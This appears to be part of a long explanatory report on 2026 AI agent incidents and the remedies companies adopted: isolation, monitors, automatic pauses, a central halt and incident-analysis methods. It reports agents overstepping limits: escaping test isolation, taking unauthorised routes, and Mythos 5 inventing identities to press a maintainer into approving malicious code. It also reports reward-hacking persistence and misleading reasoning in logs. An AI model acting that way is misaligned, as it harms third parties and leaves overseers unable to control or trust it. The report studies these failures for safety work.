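The changes to incident response are mostly policies on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve restarting it. The most important rule is that after a severe alert, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default in June, when staff needed a reason to stop the test. A tired person still has to apply the rule, and OpenAI said in August that it was working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

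Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new controls add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. OpenAI also told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, so they cannot be attributed entirely to the incident review.

A new incident tested the controls on 20 September, when a research model in training got limited internet access through a misconfigured DNS resolver, the software that looks up internet addresses. The isolation had failed again, but this time the monitoring detected the failure, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. This is more convincing evidence for the monitors than the August estimate, because nobody knew about this incident when designing them. However, one detection doesn't show how often the monitors would miss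 an incident.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described further controls. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models keep trying to break out so that staff can find the gaps. A monitor that detects a model has reached the real internet alerts the security team and automatically pauses the job. A central system called Control Room can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. For frontier research, output also stops if Control Room breaks down. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools.

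Within about three months, part of the rule about pausing had become a mechanism. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. This requirement would be a guardrail if somebody had the power to reject the documents and stop the run, but otherwise it could become mere paperwork.

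### Which tiers the remedies belong to

The table applies the action hierarchy to the main remedies. The placements are approximate because the hierarchy's categories describe hospitals. The table lists a monitor that can miss things as intermediate, even if the monitor can block an action.

| Incident | In place beforehand | Stronger actions | Intermediate actions | Weaker actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
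| Replit, July 2025 | A code freeze stated in conversation; backups that worked | Separate development and production databases | A planning mode that users can choose | Making the agent search the documentation |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A rule against destructive commands; backups stored with the data | Limited tokens, which the founder proposed | Delayed deletion on the older interface | None announced |
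| Anthropic, disclosed from July 2026 | A prompt that wrongly ruled out internet access; one layer of isolation | Stronger isolation for high-risk exercises | A classifier that blocks escapes; checks before each exercise; training on impossible tasks | Limits written as instructions; testers' commitments |
| OpenAI, 5 and 6 July 2026 | Isolation with a shared package server; security alerts | Removing the shared login; closing known routes | None announced | None announced |
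| OpenAI, August to November 2026 | The rebuilt package server; monitors that did not cover these tests | Separate virtual machines; two layers of network isolation; no live internet in training | Monitoring of reasoning; automatic pauses; a central halt; training to stop safely | Escalation rules |

Every company ordered or proposed at least one stronger action, whereas only 6.8% of the hospital recommendations that Lea and colleagues pooled were strong. The comparison favors software companies because Replit and Railway own the product that failed and can change it for every customer within days, while a hospital ward cannot redesign its infusion pumps. These incidents also attracted a lot of publicity, which gave the companies good reason to announce something more impressive than a reminder. Reviews of less prominent accidents may well lead only to a new line in a prompt.

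A company can also announce a repair without finishing it. Google's engineers found that failure to follow up was the most common weakness of their own reviews, and outsiders cannot easily check how much of each AI company's plan is in place. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate Anthropic's incidents with access to records and staff. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, a similar role in studying how its models behaved. It would be useful for outside investigators to return a year later and check which repairs still work.

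Anthropic and OpenAI had also protected their customers better than their own tests. Each company turns off some safeguards during security exercises to measure what a model can do. This is reasonable, but it removes several layers of protection at once, just when the company is asking the model to attack something. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its public models would have blocked all three of the original incidents. Anyone who turns off a safeguard, even for a good reason, should have to put another in place first.

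### Containment or motives

People who studied these incidents disagree about what went wrong. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American for *AI agents went rogue again* that the companies' failures differed, but that in every case nobody was monitoring the tests. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, put more weight on the people who set up the tests. She said that a system hacks if you ask it to, and that talk of agents "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the hacking possible.

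The case for this view is that better isolation would have prevented the harm whatever the models were like. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI also found that a different harness and prompt could reduce attacks more than a hundredfold, which shows how much a model's behavior depends on its setup.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks that explanation is incomplete. He told Scientific American that agents from several developers had repeatedly taken unauthorised routes when those looked useful. The companies have billions of dollars at stake in preventing this and still cannot. The LessWrong commentary makes a similar charge, that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic when it is not.

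The best evidence for this side comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so an escape could not explain their actions. Across 122 runs with seven models, it found 19 actions outside the permitted scope. Seventeen came from Mythos 5, two from GPT-5.6 Sol and none from the other five models. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented online identities and pressed a real software maintainer to approve malicious code, which the maintainer rejected. Some agents overstepped even when they could have completed the task as intended. If only the surroundings mattered, the models should have behaved more alike. But Martin's complaint applies to this test too, because some prompts were faulty, the institute had turned off the developers' security filters, and it did not use a purpose-built monitor to watch the test live.

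"Motive" may be too strong a word for what these models had. Anthropic found no aim beyond finishing the exercise, and OpenAI traced its agents' behaviour largely to cheating that training had rewarded and to persistence on tasks they could not solve. This is less alarming than a hidden plan, but it is not reassuring, because customers pay for that same persistence. Anthropic accepts that containment and monitoring do not address why a model acts dangerously, and it experimented with flawed training environments to try to find out.

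The two kinds of remedy also affect each other. If a barrier stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries once has a 1% chance of getting through, while an agent that tries a hundred different ways has about a 63% chance. Training that makes an agent give up sooner therefore makes the same barrier more effective. A barrier, in turn, gives developers time to notice a bad habit before it does harm. A company that improves only its isolation has to keep finding weaknesses before its own agents do, and those agents are getting better at finding them.

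A developer can isolate a test from the internet, but most customers want agents that read email, use websites and change live systems. Safety in deployment therefore has to depend more on limited permissions, monitoring and the model's own conduct.

### A standard method for agent incidents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, proposed a common method for investigating incidents. Drawing on systems safety, it sorts causes into three groups: system factors (how developers built and trained the agent), contextual factors (the situation the agent met), and cognitive factors (how the agent handled that situation, such as misunderstanding a request). The paper also recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request.

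Anthropic's worst incident fits the method well. The practice tasks missing from Mythos 5's training were a system factor, the open connection and the false prompt were contextual factors, and the biased reasoning was a cognitive factor. In its first review, Anthropic focused on the context and mostly accepted the model's reasoning as stated. An investigator required to examine all three groups would have had reason to question that reasoning sooner. The call for better records is also sound, since published accounts of the PocketOS case disagree about which company's key the agent used.

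However, logs alone would not have corrected Anthropic's mistake, because the log had misled the company. The correction came from restarting the model with altered evidence. Investigators can do that only if the developer keeps the exact version of the model and enough of its environment to recreate the incident, and gives them access to both. When an agent runs on another company's model, as at PocketOS, the user and the maker of the editor may both be unable to provide that access.

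The three groups of causes also centre on the agent. Some of the most important events in these cases were decisions by people, such as the advice on 27 June to let a test continue or the choice of the more usable version of Mythos 5. An investigator could file these decisions under system or context, but would be less likely to overlook them if the method included questions specifically about them.

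The proposal also focuses on finding causes rather than choosing remedies. Hospitals have had detailed methods for finding causes for decades, yet their reviews still mostly recommend training and new policies. The Joint Commission's rules for hospital plans would fill much of this gap, especially the requirement to measure whether the changes worked. For an agent, this measurement could be unusually direct, because the company could recreate the incident, run it a thousand times with the remedy in place, and publish how often the agent still did harm.
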